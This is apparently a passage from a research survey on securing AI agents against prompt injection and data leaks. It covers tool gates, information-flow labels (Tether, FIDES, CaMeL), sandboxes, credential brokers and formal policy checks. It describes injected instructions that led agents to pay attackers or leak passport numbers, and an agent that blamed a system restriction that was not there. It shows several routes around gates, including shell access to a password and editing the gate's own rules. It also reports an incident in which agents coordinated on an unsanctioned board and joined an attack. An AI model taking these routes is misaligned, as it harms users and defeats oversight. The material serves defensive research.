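In 122 of 288 attack runs, the agent tried to send money to the attacker's account or set the attacker's password, and the gate blocked every attempt.

Most of Progent's failures involved requests such as "pay the bill", where the user does not say whose account should receive the money. A policy based on that request cannot restrict the recipient, so it allows payment to the attacker's account. NOMOS's rule about known recipients applies however the user words the request. But it also blocked payment of one legitimate bill, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

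The comparison favours NOMOS in some respects, because NOMOS's developers ran it and gave their system a policy document that Progent did not have. They had revised that document after the first version caused trouble on harmless tasks. Progent's published code contains no hand-written policies, so they could test only its automatic version. The difference in task success without attacks could be due to chance, since there were only 16 user tasks. The clearest result is that a general rule about recipients can cover cases where the user's request gives too little information for a task-specific policy.

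### How much useful work does a gate block?

The banking tasks are a favourable case for a gate, because customers usually name the people they want to pay. Yu and colleagues also tested gates with similar rules on AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Task success without attacks, no gate | Task success without attacks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
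| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

On Slack, the gate stopped every attack but made the agent almost useless. A typical Slack task is to summarise an article a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. To do this, the agent has to open a link from a message, which the rule blocks because the user never named the link. Many attacks also work by getting the agent to act on something it has read, and the rule can't distinguish a colleague's link from an attacker's because it checks only whether the user named the target.

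A looser rule might accept links from trusted colleagues, but an attacker could then try to plant a link in a colleague's message. Yu and colleagues did not test such exceptions. For this kind of work, a company may have to let the gate block most tasks, have a person approve each unfamiliar target, or accept some remaining risk of attack.

Rules can also be too broad. The rule against modifying basic economy flights blocked customers who only wanted to upgrade their cabin, which the airline's policy allows. In another case, a customer agreed to a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate had already counted the customer's approval as used, so it blocked the retry. The agent could have asked for approval again, but it blamed a system restriction and transferred the customer to a human.

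Agents do not always recover from a correct refusal. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini kept hitting the same gate and failed all five attempts. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden call does not run, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

### Permitted calls that still do harm

Attacks on the banking tasks had a 0% success rate against NOMOS, but users still lost $710 across 8 of the 288 attack runs. In those runs, the agent followed a planted instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone in the user's transaction history instead of the attacker. The gate allowed the payments because its policy accepts known recipients, and the benchmark counted the attacks as failures because the attacker did not get what they wanted.

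With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 attack runs, for a total of $41,250. Four of the payments were for $10,000 each and went out during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The rule against changes the user did not ask for should have stopped them, but the gate treated any payment to a known recipient as requested by the user.

An attacker might also become a known recipient by sending the user a small payment, because the banking rule accepts any account in the transaction history. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create transactions, so these tests did not measure the risk. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy could count only outgoing payments, or require the user to confirm a recipient taken from the history.

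In one of the travel tasks, the user asked Llama to send an ordinary message to an e-mail address. The attacker asked for the user's passport and credit card numbers to go to the same address, and Llama sent them. The policy allowed the agent to send personal details to addresses the user had named, so the gate had no grounds to block the call based on the tool or the recipient. Stopping the leak would have required a rule restricting what information the agent could put in that message.

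## Can software stop harm built from permitted steps?

A coding agent can leak a file through permitted calls, just as Llama leaked the user's passport number. Suppose an agent may read a company's server inventory, copy files in its workspace and upload a status report to an outside site. Each step is harmless by itself, but the agent can leak the inventory by copying it over the report and then uploading the report. A gate that judges each call separately could prevent this only by banning one of the steps altogether.

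### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control, an idea from the 1970s, gives each piece of data a label and updates the labels as the data moves. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, apply it to coding agents. Tether is a monitor developed at Google DeepMind and Google. Its example policy has four confidentiality labels, in this order:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

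In general, data may move to a place with the same label or a higher one, but not to a lower one. When a program combines data from several sources, the result takes the highest label among them. This operation is called a join and written ⊔:

Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive

A copy of a file takes the original's label. When the agent reads a file, the file's label is combined with the label of the agent's context (the text the model works from), and anything the agent then writes also carries the context's label. Copying a file without displaying it doesn't change the context's label, so an agent can move a secret file without adding restrictions to its later work.

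A separate pair of labels, Trusted < Untrusted, covers integrity. The join works the same way, so a note based on a trusted file and an untrusted web page is untrusted. Confidentiality labels control where data may go, and integrity labels control what that data may influence, such as the recipient of a payment.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list everyone allowed to read a document. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If the passport number's label had listed only the user as a reader, a gate could have refused to send the number to anyone else, even at an address the user had named.

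### The same upload, allowed and then denied

In Tether's main example, the inventory `servers.csv` starts as Sensitive and `report.txt` as Public. The policy allows an upload to an outside site only if the file's label is Public. The agent then runs three commands:

| Command | Label of `report.txt` before | Decision | Label of `report.txt` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow | Public |
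| Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, and only the label has changed. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, the label carries over each time and Tether still denies the upload. The agent can, however, copy a public template and upload the result.

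A rule could instead search a log of past actions, as in Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar. A Dogwood rule can block the upload of a file copied from the inventory, but it misses a chain of two copies, which needs another rule. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering every chain of up to k copies takes this many patterns:

m + m² + … + mᵏ

A rule that lists each sequence would need 120 patterns to cover three ways of copying in chains of up to four copies, and a chain of five would still get past it. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after someone read the inventory, but it would also block the harmless template. A label avoids this because it stores the relevant part of a file's history with the file.

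### Running a command before allowing it

To update the labels, a monitor has to establish what each command does. That is hard for a coding agent, because a command such as "run this Python script" reveals almost nothing about which files the script will open. Running the script would reveal it, but by then the script might have leaked or deleted something. Tether therefore runs each command provisionally:

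1. It places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, write to it or contact another computer.
3. It holds outgoing network requests at a local proxy.
4. It translates the record into a few simple actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against the policy.
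5. If the policy allows them all, it makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

System calls show that a script read one file and wrote another, but not whether data passed between them. Tether therefore treats the second file as if it contained data from the first. Secrecy rules need this kind of stricter substitute, but it causes some false alarms. For example, a search through every file on a computer also opens the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

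### How well Tether worked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two sets of tests for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (work on live software services). In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task.

| Test set | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
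| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files. Reads of sensitive files, such as those opened by broad searches, caused 17, and contact with sites not declared in the task caused 7.

Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 315 of the same 344 attacks and 155 of the 1,590 harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy to read, it blocked 55 harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but let through 37 attacks instead of 29. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which a reviewer cannot detect from the command alone.

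The perfect score covers only attacks within Tether's scope. The researchers left out runs that they could not replay to the end, for example because they could not imitate an outside service. They also left out runs with background processes or database queries, whose effects Tether does not yet model, and attacks that depend on the meaning of what the agent writes. They do not say how many runs they left out. Among the omitted runs that they could replay, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena depended on meaning. Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, by banning background processes and databases outright, but this would also stop legitimate work.

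The false-alarm rates may also be optimistic. A language model helped to write the policy, and the researchers revised it after testing drafts on the benchmarks' own runs, so a new company's tasks might trigger more alarms. Even at the combined rate of 4.7%, false alarms would far outnumber attacks if attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, then in 10,000 runs Tether would block about 470 harmless runs along with all 10 attacks, assuming the attacks are in scope.

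Recorded agents also cannot adapt to being blocked. In a separate test, the researchers told a live agent, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past Tether in ten tasks. The attack success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed the gaps the agent found. One early version failed to track hard links, which give the same file a second name.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

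Labels on files do not stop planted text from changing what an agent decides to do. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by locking the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder about a meeting. A planning model turns the request into a short program that fetches the e-mail, extracts the address and sends the reminder. This model never receives the e-mail's text. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns only an address. An instruction in the e-mail to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program has no such step.

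The planted text could still make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL's developers pointed out this weakness in the two-model split, which Willison had proposed in 2023. They addressed it by having the software that runs the program record where every value came from and who may read it. The address came from an e-mail, so it is untrusted. A policy can require a trusted recipient before the send step runs, in which case the user may have to approve the address.

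*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests suggest that it reduces task completion more than this. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, without any attacks. It completed 49 and blocked 26. In the other 22, the plan did not do what the user had asked, which a stronger model might have avoided. CaMeL completed 28 of 40 office tasks but only 6 of 21 on Slack. Nikolaou and colleagues did not run the same model without CaMeL, so the total reduction in completed tasks is unclear, but CaMeL's rules directly prevented the 26 blocked tasks.

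*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly written attacks. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5% compared with 17.5% for an undefended agent. However, its task success rate was only 27.5%. PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks and had a task success rate of 90%. A company that can tolerate an occasional successful attack might prefer PromptArmor. CaMeL makes more sense where one wrong payment or leak would do serious harm.

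### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can disappear when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which every agent runs CaMeL. A coordinating agent gets a list of job applicants from a database agent, then asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the list to an outside e-mail address.

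The database agent and the coordinator both treat the planted line as data, and their plans do not change. But the text loses its "untrusted" tag when the coordinator puts the summary into its written request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model treats the planted line as an instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

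The researchers send instructions and data through separate channels, so the tags survive. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL independently, and zero with the separate channels. The researchers set no policies on where data could go, so these figures measure only how well CaMeL protected the plans. The separate channels reduced task success, though only modestly with the strongest models.

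### FIDES: revealing one bit at a time

Some requests require an agent to read before it plans. For example, a user may ask an assistant to check three e-mails and create a calendar event if one proposes a meeting. CaMeL can handle such a choice if its planning model writes it into the program beforehand. Microsoft's FIDES instead lets the agent plan step by step while hiding risky data from it.

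When a tool returns data that would raise the label of the agent's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the agent only the variable's name. In the calendar example, a separate model without tools reads the e-mails and answers yes or no when asked if they contain a meeting request. The policy can let the agent see this answer because a yes or no leaves almost no room for a planted instruction. The separate model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading it.

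Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An agent without controls fell for 152 attacks. After the researchers corrected cases that the benchmark had misjudged, no attack succeeded against any agent that enforced the label rules. The agents differed in how many ordinary tasks they completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | No controls | Label rules alone | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
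| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered part of the loss on three of the four task groups. It increased the loss on travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. This test didn't include the yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show how much they would add.

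FIDES tracks data that passes directly from one place to another. It does not prevent someone from inferring a secret from which tools the agent calls. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint. In 40 cases where data had affected an action only indirectly, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint missed 3. In 140 cases where no tracked data had reached the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised 1.

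### Rules about the order of steps

Sometimes harm comes from the order of an agent's actions or from a missing step. A company might let a security agent disconnect a computer from the network, but only after a person approves. It might also require the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time and do not naturally express such rules.

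CaMeLoT checks the complete plan before CaMeL runs it. It converts the program into a finite set of states and searches every path through them for a violation. If it finds one, it sends the planning model a description of the faulty path so the model can repair the plan. The check also covers some rules that no monitor can enforce step by step. For example, it can reject a plan that never resolves or escalates a ticket. It cannot guarantee that the planned steps will succeed when the plan runs.

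Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the result shows what the added check can cover, but not how often agents make such mistakes.

Many agents choose each step as they go, so a monitor has no complete plan to check and must rely on the record of earlier steps. Kekatos and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs and showed how much depends on that record. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The tool names are identical, but in the harmless run the payee appears in the transaction history, while in the attacked run the account number appears only in an e-mail.

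A rule that flags every transfer caught 79% of successful banking attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to unfamiliar payees reduced these figures to 70% and 24%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 runs with other models, the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none.

Kekatos and colleagues could not test most rules about approvals or time limits, because the benchmarks had not recorded the necessary facts:

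| Benchmark | Runs or records with an explicit approval | Times of actions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0 of 6,899 | Not recorded |
| STAC | 6 of 483 | Not recorded |
| R-Judge | 2 of 571 | Not recorded |

The benchmarks also did not record the state of the system before and after each action, or whether anyone could undo the action. In AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start, so they have no chance to approve anything later. In τ-bench the agent talks with a simulated customer, who gave permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs, but τ-bench has no attacks. The researchers had to write their own logs to test time limits. In those tests, the monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. A company that wants such rules would have to make its agents' software record approvals and times in a form the agent cannot forge.

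### When every label rises

Labels rise whenever data mixes, and they rarely come down without an exception. An agent that reads one confidential file may carry the Sensitive label for the rest of its session, even while it writes a public notice about something else. Researchers call this label creep, and it explains much of the drop on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0% when Costa and colleagues enforced label rules without hiding any data.

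In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through teams of agents, without running any language models. The spread slowed when agents sent data directly to one another instead of through intermediaries, when there were more agents, and when one agent handled all the sensitive tools. But direct links take a lot of work to monitor, since five fully connected agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. Labels still spread even in the best layout, so they concluded that design alone cannot prevent the loss of useful work.

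The alternative is to let some data out deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes declassification, which releases specified sensitive information, from endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. A company might declassify a sales total but not the individual sales, or endorse a supplier's new bank details after confirming them by phone.

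Each exception creates a specific weakness in the control. A yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 14 of them can convey any four-digit PIN, so a policy that allows such answers should also limit their number. Asking a person to approve each release works only while they read the requests. Willison worries that users who face constant prompts will start approving everything.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that uses a content checker when sensitive records might reach an unknown recipient. The checker compares the outgoing message with all the records that could have influenced it, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact copies. Because anything it misses can leak a secret, the checker is part of the trusted base, along with anyone who can approve a release.

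### Harm that breaks no flow rule

An agent with permission to edit a program can insert a flaw into it. Tether would allow this because the edited file stays in the right place with the right label, and no secret leaves the company. FIDES has a similar gap. An attacker's e-mail can cause the model that reads messages to return an empty summary. The agent then sends it to the right person, who may not realise that anything is missing.

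R-Judge is a set of agent records that human reviewers labelled safe or unsafe. It includes many harms of this kind, such as false information and dangerous advice. The general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 24% of its unsafe records and 16% of its safe ones, so they did little to distinguish the two.

Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model to classify such actions, so that fixed rules can decide which to allow. As with *ActGov*, an attacker who fooled the model would get past the rules.

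## What keeps an agent from going around the gate?

Tool gates and data-flow monitors can block only the actions that reach them. Suppose a company puts its payment tool behind a gate that allows payments of up to $500 to known suppliers. The agent also has a shell for preparing spreadsheets, and the shell runs any command the agent gives it. The password for the payment service is in a file on the same computer. The agent can use the shell to read the password and bypass the gate by sending a $50,000 payment request directly to the service, which accepts the password.

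The gate does not meet Anderson's requirement of complete mediation, which is that every route to an action must pass through the check. AWS's gate, for example, covers only the tool traffic that goes through its gateway, so a company using it has to close the other routes itself.

A second gate that reads shell commands could miss a payment request hidden inside a script. Limiting what the running program can reach is more dependable. Anthropic calls this containment, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures have been failures of containment. In the payment example, a sandbox can hide the password file from the shell, and an outbound allowlist can stop the shell from contacting the payment service. A credential broker can replace the password with a short-lived token that someone who only copies it cannot use.

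### What a sandbox shares with its host

A sandbox limits which files, networks and other programs the code inside it can reach. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel processes every program's system calls, so a flaw in the host computer's kernel can give a hostile program control of the whole machine. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020) places the common designs on a spectrum by how much work they move out of the host kernel.

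A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but the program still calls the host kernel directly. A filter can block some of these system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. A strict filter therefore breaks ordinary software, but a filter loose enough to run that software leaves much of the kernel exposed.

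gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a substitute kernel called the Sentry in between. The Sentry has its own version of each system call it supports and passes none straight through. If a program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry answers from its own table without contacting the host. It does make some calls to the host kernel, but only from a restricted set. gVisor explains that an attacker would need to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The cost is that programs cannot use any kernel feature that the Sentry lacks.

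A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel. Firecracker, which AWS built for its cloud services, treats this guest kernel as untrusted and relies on the processor's virtualization features to confine it. A program called a monitor supplies the few virtual devices the guest needs. Firecracker's monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the usual alternative. Each microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, so a company can create one for each task and then discard it.

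| Sandbox | Kernel that the agent's code calls | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, usually through a filter | The host kernel, the filter's settings and the hardware |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, its helper process, the host system and the hardware |
| Firecracker | Its own guest kernel | The monitor, the host kernel and the hardware |

Besides its own small monitor, Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, which adds another 120,000 lines of code. It also uses the host kernel to manage memory and storage. This is still far too much code for the complete testing that Anderson required.

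The Protocol Institute recommends microVMs as the default for code that an organisation can't trust. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware alone makes a system safer, because much depends on the supporting software. gVisor's developers have an interest in that comparison, but the point is sound. All three designs run on a processor shared with other programs, and none can fully prevent attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing and other side effects.

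An agent inside a well-configured sandbox cannot reach the host's other files and programs or another customer's data, but it can still use everything the owner has put inside. If the owner copies the payment password into a microVM, the agent can read it as easily as it could on an ordinary computer.

### The default settings of a coding agent

Anthropic isolates each of its main agent products differently. According to Willison (2026), its chat service runs code in gVisor, while Claude Code, its coding agent, uses the operating system's sandbox features when it runs on a developer's computer. Cowork, an agent for office tasks, uses a full virtual machine.

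According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the Claude Code sandbox covers shell commands and any programs they start. The operating system enforces the limits on the running program, so they hold even if a command does more than its name suggests. Claude Code's other tools, such as those for editing files or fetching web pages, run outside this sandbox under separate permission rules. Anthropic also offers a package that can sandbox the whole Claude Code program.

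By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder but can read most of the computer. They can read the standard files where developers keep cloud credentials and login keys unless someone blocks access to those files, so the shell in the payment example could still read the password. The network rules would offer more protection, because Claude Code approves no domains in advance and asks the user before a command contacts a new one.

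Claude Code's defaults also allow work to continue without the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. If a command fails because of sandbox limits, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission rules. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and a company that wants a hard control has to do so.

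### Approved destinations

An outbound allowlist lists the network destinations an agent may contact. A proxy, which is a program that forwards network requests, checks each request against the list and refuses any destination that isn't on it. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, and the sandbox must have no other route to the internet. If only a setting directs programs to the proxy, the allowlist is a soft control. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the sandbox's only network connection leads to the proxy.

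File limits and network limits depend on each other. The software news site InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's reasoning that an agent with open network access could send out any login key it can read, and an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Network rules are still needed with a stronger kernel boundary such as gVisor, which leaves those rules to the system around it.

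If the payment service isn't on the list, the shell cannot contact it, even with the right password. But the agent can still send the password to any destination that is on the list, and someone elsewhere could then use it.

Broad entries make this easier. A company might approve every address under a large cloud provider's domain because it stores files there. An attacker can rent storage under the same domain, and the proxy would then allow the agent to upload files to the attacker's storage. Approving only the exact address of the company's own storage would block those uploads.

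A precise address doesn't help when one site serves many customers. An agent allowed to use a code-sharing site to update the company's project might also be able to post to an attacker's project there. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the site's name and does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot tell the two projects apart. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures over permitted network routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

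A proxy that decrypts traffic can check which account a request uses and search the request for passwords. But the proxy holds readable copies of everything the agent sends, so it becomes a valuable target. It may also miss a secret that the agent has reworded or encoded. An allowlist therefore relies on trusting the proxy, the network rules that force traffic through it, the people who edit the list, and the approved services, any of which might pass data on.

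Separate sandboxes do not guarantee that agents are isolated from one another either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. According to the report, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

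### Tokens that only one holder can use

A password or an ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. A credential broker reduces this risk by checking the agent's identity and issuing a separate token for each task, covering only the resources that task needs. These tokens typically last 5 to 15 minutes, according to the Protocol Institute.

The broker can also bind the token to a cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out the internet standard for this, also known as RFC 9449. It works in four steps:

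1. The program that will use the token, called the client, creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The client asks for a token and signs the request with its private key. The broker ties the token to the public key.
3. For each later request, the client signs a new proof. The proof contains the request's type and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
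4. The service that receives the request checks the signature, the contents of the proof and whether the token belongs to the same key. If anything doesn't match, it refuses.

The protection depends on what an attacker manages to obtain:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The token alone | Nothing |
| The token and one signed proof | Send a request of the same type to the same address until the proof expires, unless the service rejects repeats |
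| Control of the client | Make any request the token allows while the client is online |
| The token and the private key | Make any request the token allows, from anywhere, until the token expires |

Secure hardware can prevent the last case by never releasing the private key, but an attacker who controls the client can still send the hardware proofs to sign.

Someone who controls the client could also sign proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs with future dates on an office computer and later uses them on another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value. If a service doesn't require one, the standard recommends short-lived tokens, because a proof works only with the token it was made for.

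The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, where a payment's amount and recipient would normally appear, so it would be just as valid for a payment of $50,000 as for one of $50. Any limit on the amount has to come from the token's scope, the payment service or the gate.

Binding a token to a key therefore stops outsiders who copy the token, but not the agent that holds the key. If the company gives its agent a bound payment token, planted text could still lead the agent to use it from the shell. The company can prevent this by giving the key to the gate instead. The agent then sends its payment request to the gate, which checks it, signs it and forwards it to the payment service. If the service accepts only tokens bound to the gate's key, the agent has no other way to pay, even with a shell and an open network connection.

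The web version of Claude Code handles access to code in a similar way. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, runs inside the sandbox but connects to a proxy service that keeps the real access token outside. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials kept out of a sandbox can't be stolen from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself.

This arrangement makes the broker, the gate and the payment service all part of the trusted base. The Protocol Institute warns that the broker becomes critical infrastructure, and that a template with too broad a scope gives the agent standing access again through a series of short-lived tokens.

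### Rules within the agent's reach

Even if every payment goes through the gate, an agent that can edit the gate's rules can raise the limit to $50,000 and then make a permitted payment. The Protocol Institute therefore requires that the agent be unable to modify the policy or any switch for shutting the agent down.

A coding agent's job is to edit files, so it is easy to let it edit the gate's own settings by mistake. Claude Code keeps some of its sandbox settings in the project folder, where sandboxed commands can normally write, so those settings need separate protection. In some projects, the sandbox also lets commands write to a shared Git folder so that the agent can save its changes, but it blocks changes to Git's configuration and to the scripts that Git runs automatically.

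A company can also set rules centrally for all its developers, but not all of these rules override local settings. If the company requires the sandbox, a developer cannot turn it off. But Claude Code combines lists from all its settings files, so a developer can add entries that loosen the policy. Administrators can lock the lists of readable folders and approved domains, but not the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit a developer's settings could therefore add a command to that list.

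## What can be proved about an access rule?

A company can close every route around a gate and lock the gate's settings, and the gate may still enforce the wrong rule. Tests catch some mistakes, but nobody can test every possible request. A proof can cover them all at once, but what it establishes depends on which of three claims it addresses:

- The policy matches its author's intention.
- The engine that evaluates the policy applies it correctly.
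- The protected program offers no other way to take the forbidden action.

Each claim can fail while the other two hold. AWS's sample rule for refunds of "$500 or less" refused a refund of exactly $500, so the policy didn't match its description. At Gnosis Pay, the software that applied the rules accepted forged approvals. An agent with a shell and the payment password could bypass even a gate that worked perfectly.

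### Searching for a counterexample

A tool can check a policy against its author's intention by translating the policy into a logical formula and having a solver search for a request that breaks the author's expectations. In an AWS example using Cedar, a shop offers a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone then edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The edit looks stricter because it adds a condition.

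Let q be the number of items, and let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. The two versions of the discount rule become:

old = (q ≥ 50) and not L

new = (q ≥ 50) and not (L and q > 200)

To find out whether the new policy allows any request that the old one denied, the solver looks for values that satisfy:

new and not old

The new rule requires at least 50 items. The old rule denies an order of that size only if L is true, and the new rule then allows it only if q is at most 200. The formula therefore simplifies to:

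L and 50 ≤ q ≤ 200

A single solution is enough to show that the edit loosened the policy. AWS's example is an order for 73 limited-edition items, and 150 other quantities would also work. The old policy could allow something that the new one denies only if L were both true and false. No solution exists, which proves that the edit removed no discounts.

Cedar's analysis tool reports the discount rule as "more permissive" and the unchanged refund rule as "equivalent". It can't determine whether the shop wanted to sell limited editions at a discount, so a person still has to read the result.

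Some checks need only one version of the policy. The tool can find a rule that never allows anything because it requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. It can also find one that allows everything because it accepts orders of 100 or more and those under 100. Unlike NOMOS's simpler checks, the analysis covers how rules interact. In one of AWS's examples, a `permit` rule allows Gold customers refunds under $100, but a `forbid` rule blocks all their refunds under $500, so the `permit` rule has no effect. AgentCore runs this analysis when a customer tries to attach policies to a gateway, and blocks the attachment if it finds such an error.

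AWS was already using the method on the access rules of its cloud services. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool called Zelkova that compares two policies in this way. Suppose a customer lets everyone read files matching `reports/*`, but blocks files matching `reports/private/*`. Zelkova can compare this policy with a reference policy that blocks every file with "private" in its name. The customer's policy is more permissive because it lets people read `reports/2026/private/pay.csv`.

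If the translation into a formula is only approximate, the analysis could miss a real difference or report a false one. Cutler and colleagues (2024), who introduced Cedar, explain that they limited the language so that it could be translated exactly. But the analysis considers one request at a time, so it would find nothing wrong with a policy that allows ten refunds of $499.

### Does the engine follow the policy?

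Cedar's production engine is written in Rust. Cedar's developers also wrote a model of the engine in Lean, a language for programs and proofs whose kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. They proved that the model denies any request that no rule permits, that a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule, and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

Those proofs cover the Lean model, not the Rust code that customers use. To check that the two agree, the developers use differential random testing, in which a program generates random policies and requests, runs them through both versions and reports any difference. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the component that checks policies for errors, while random testing exposed 21 more across Cedar. The proofs alone would therefore have left many bugs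 in place. But random tests cannot cover every input, and it remains unproved that the Rust code matches the model.

Anthropic took a similar approach with FlashProve, a prototype for proving which AI model produced a given reply. It has a fast checker in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team still doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all match.

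Tether avoids this gap in its policy engine, because the Lean definition that the proofs cover is also the program that makes the decisions. Sistla and colleagues proved four properties that hold for any policy:

- Adding a rule that allows an action never cancels another rule's denial.
- If one policy requires a second one, nothing in the first can override a denial by the second.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
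- A denied action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

Without the last property, an attacker might use refused requests to change the labels.

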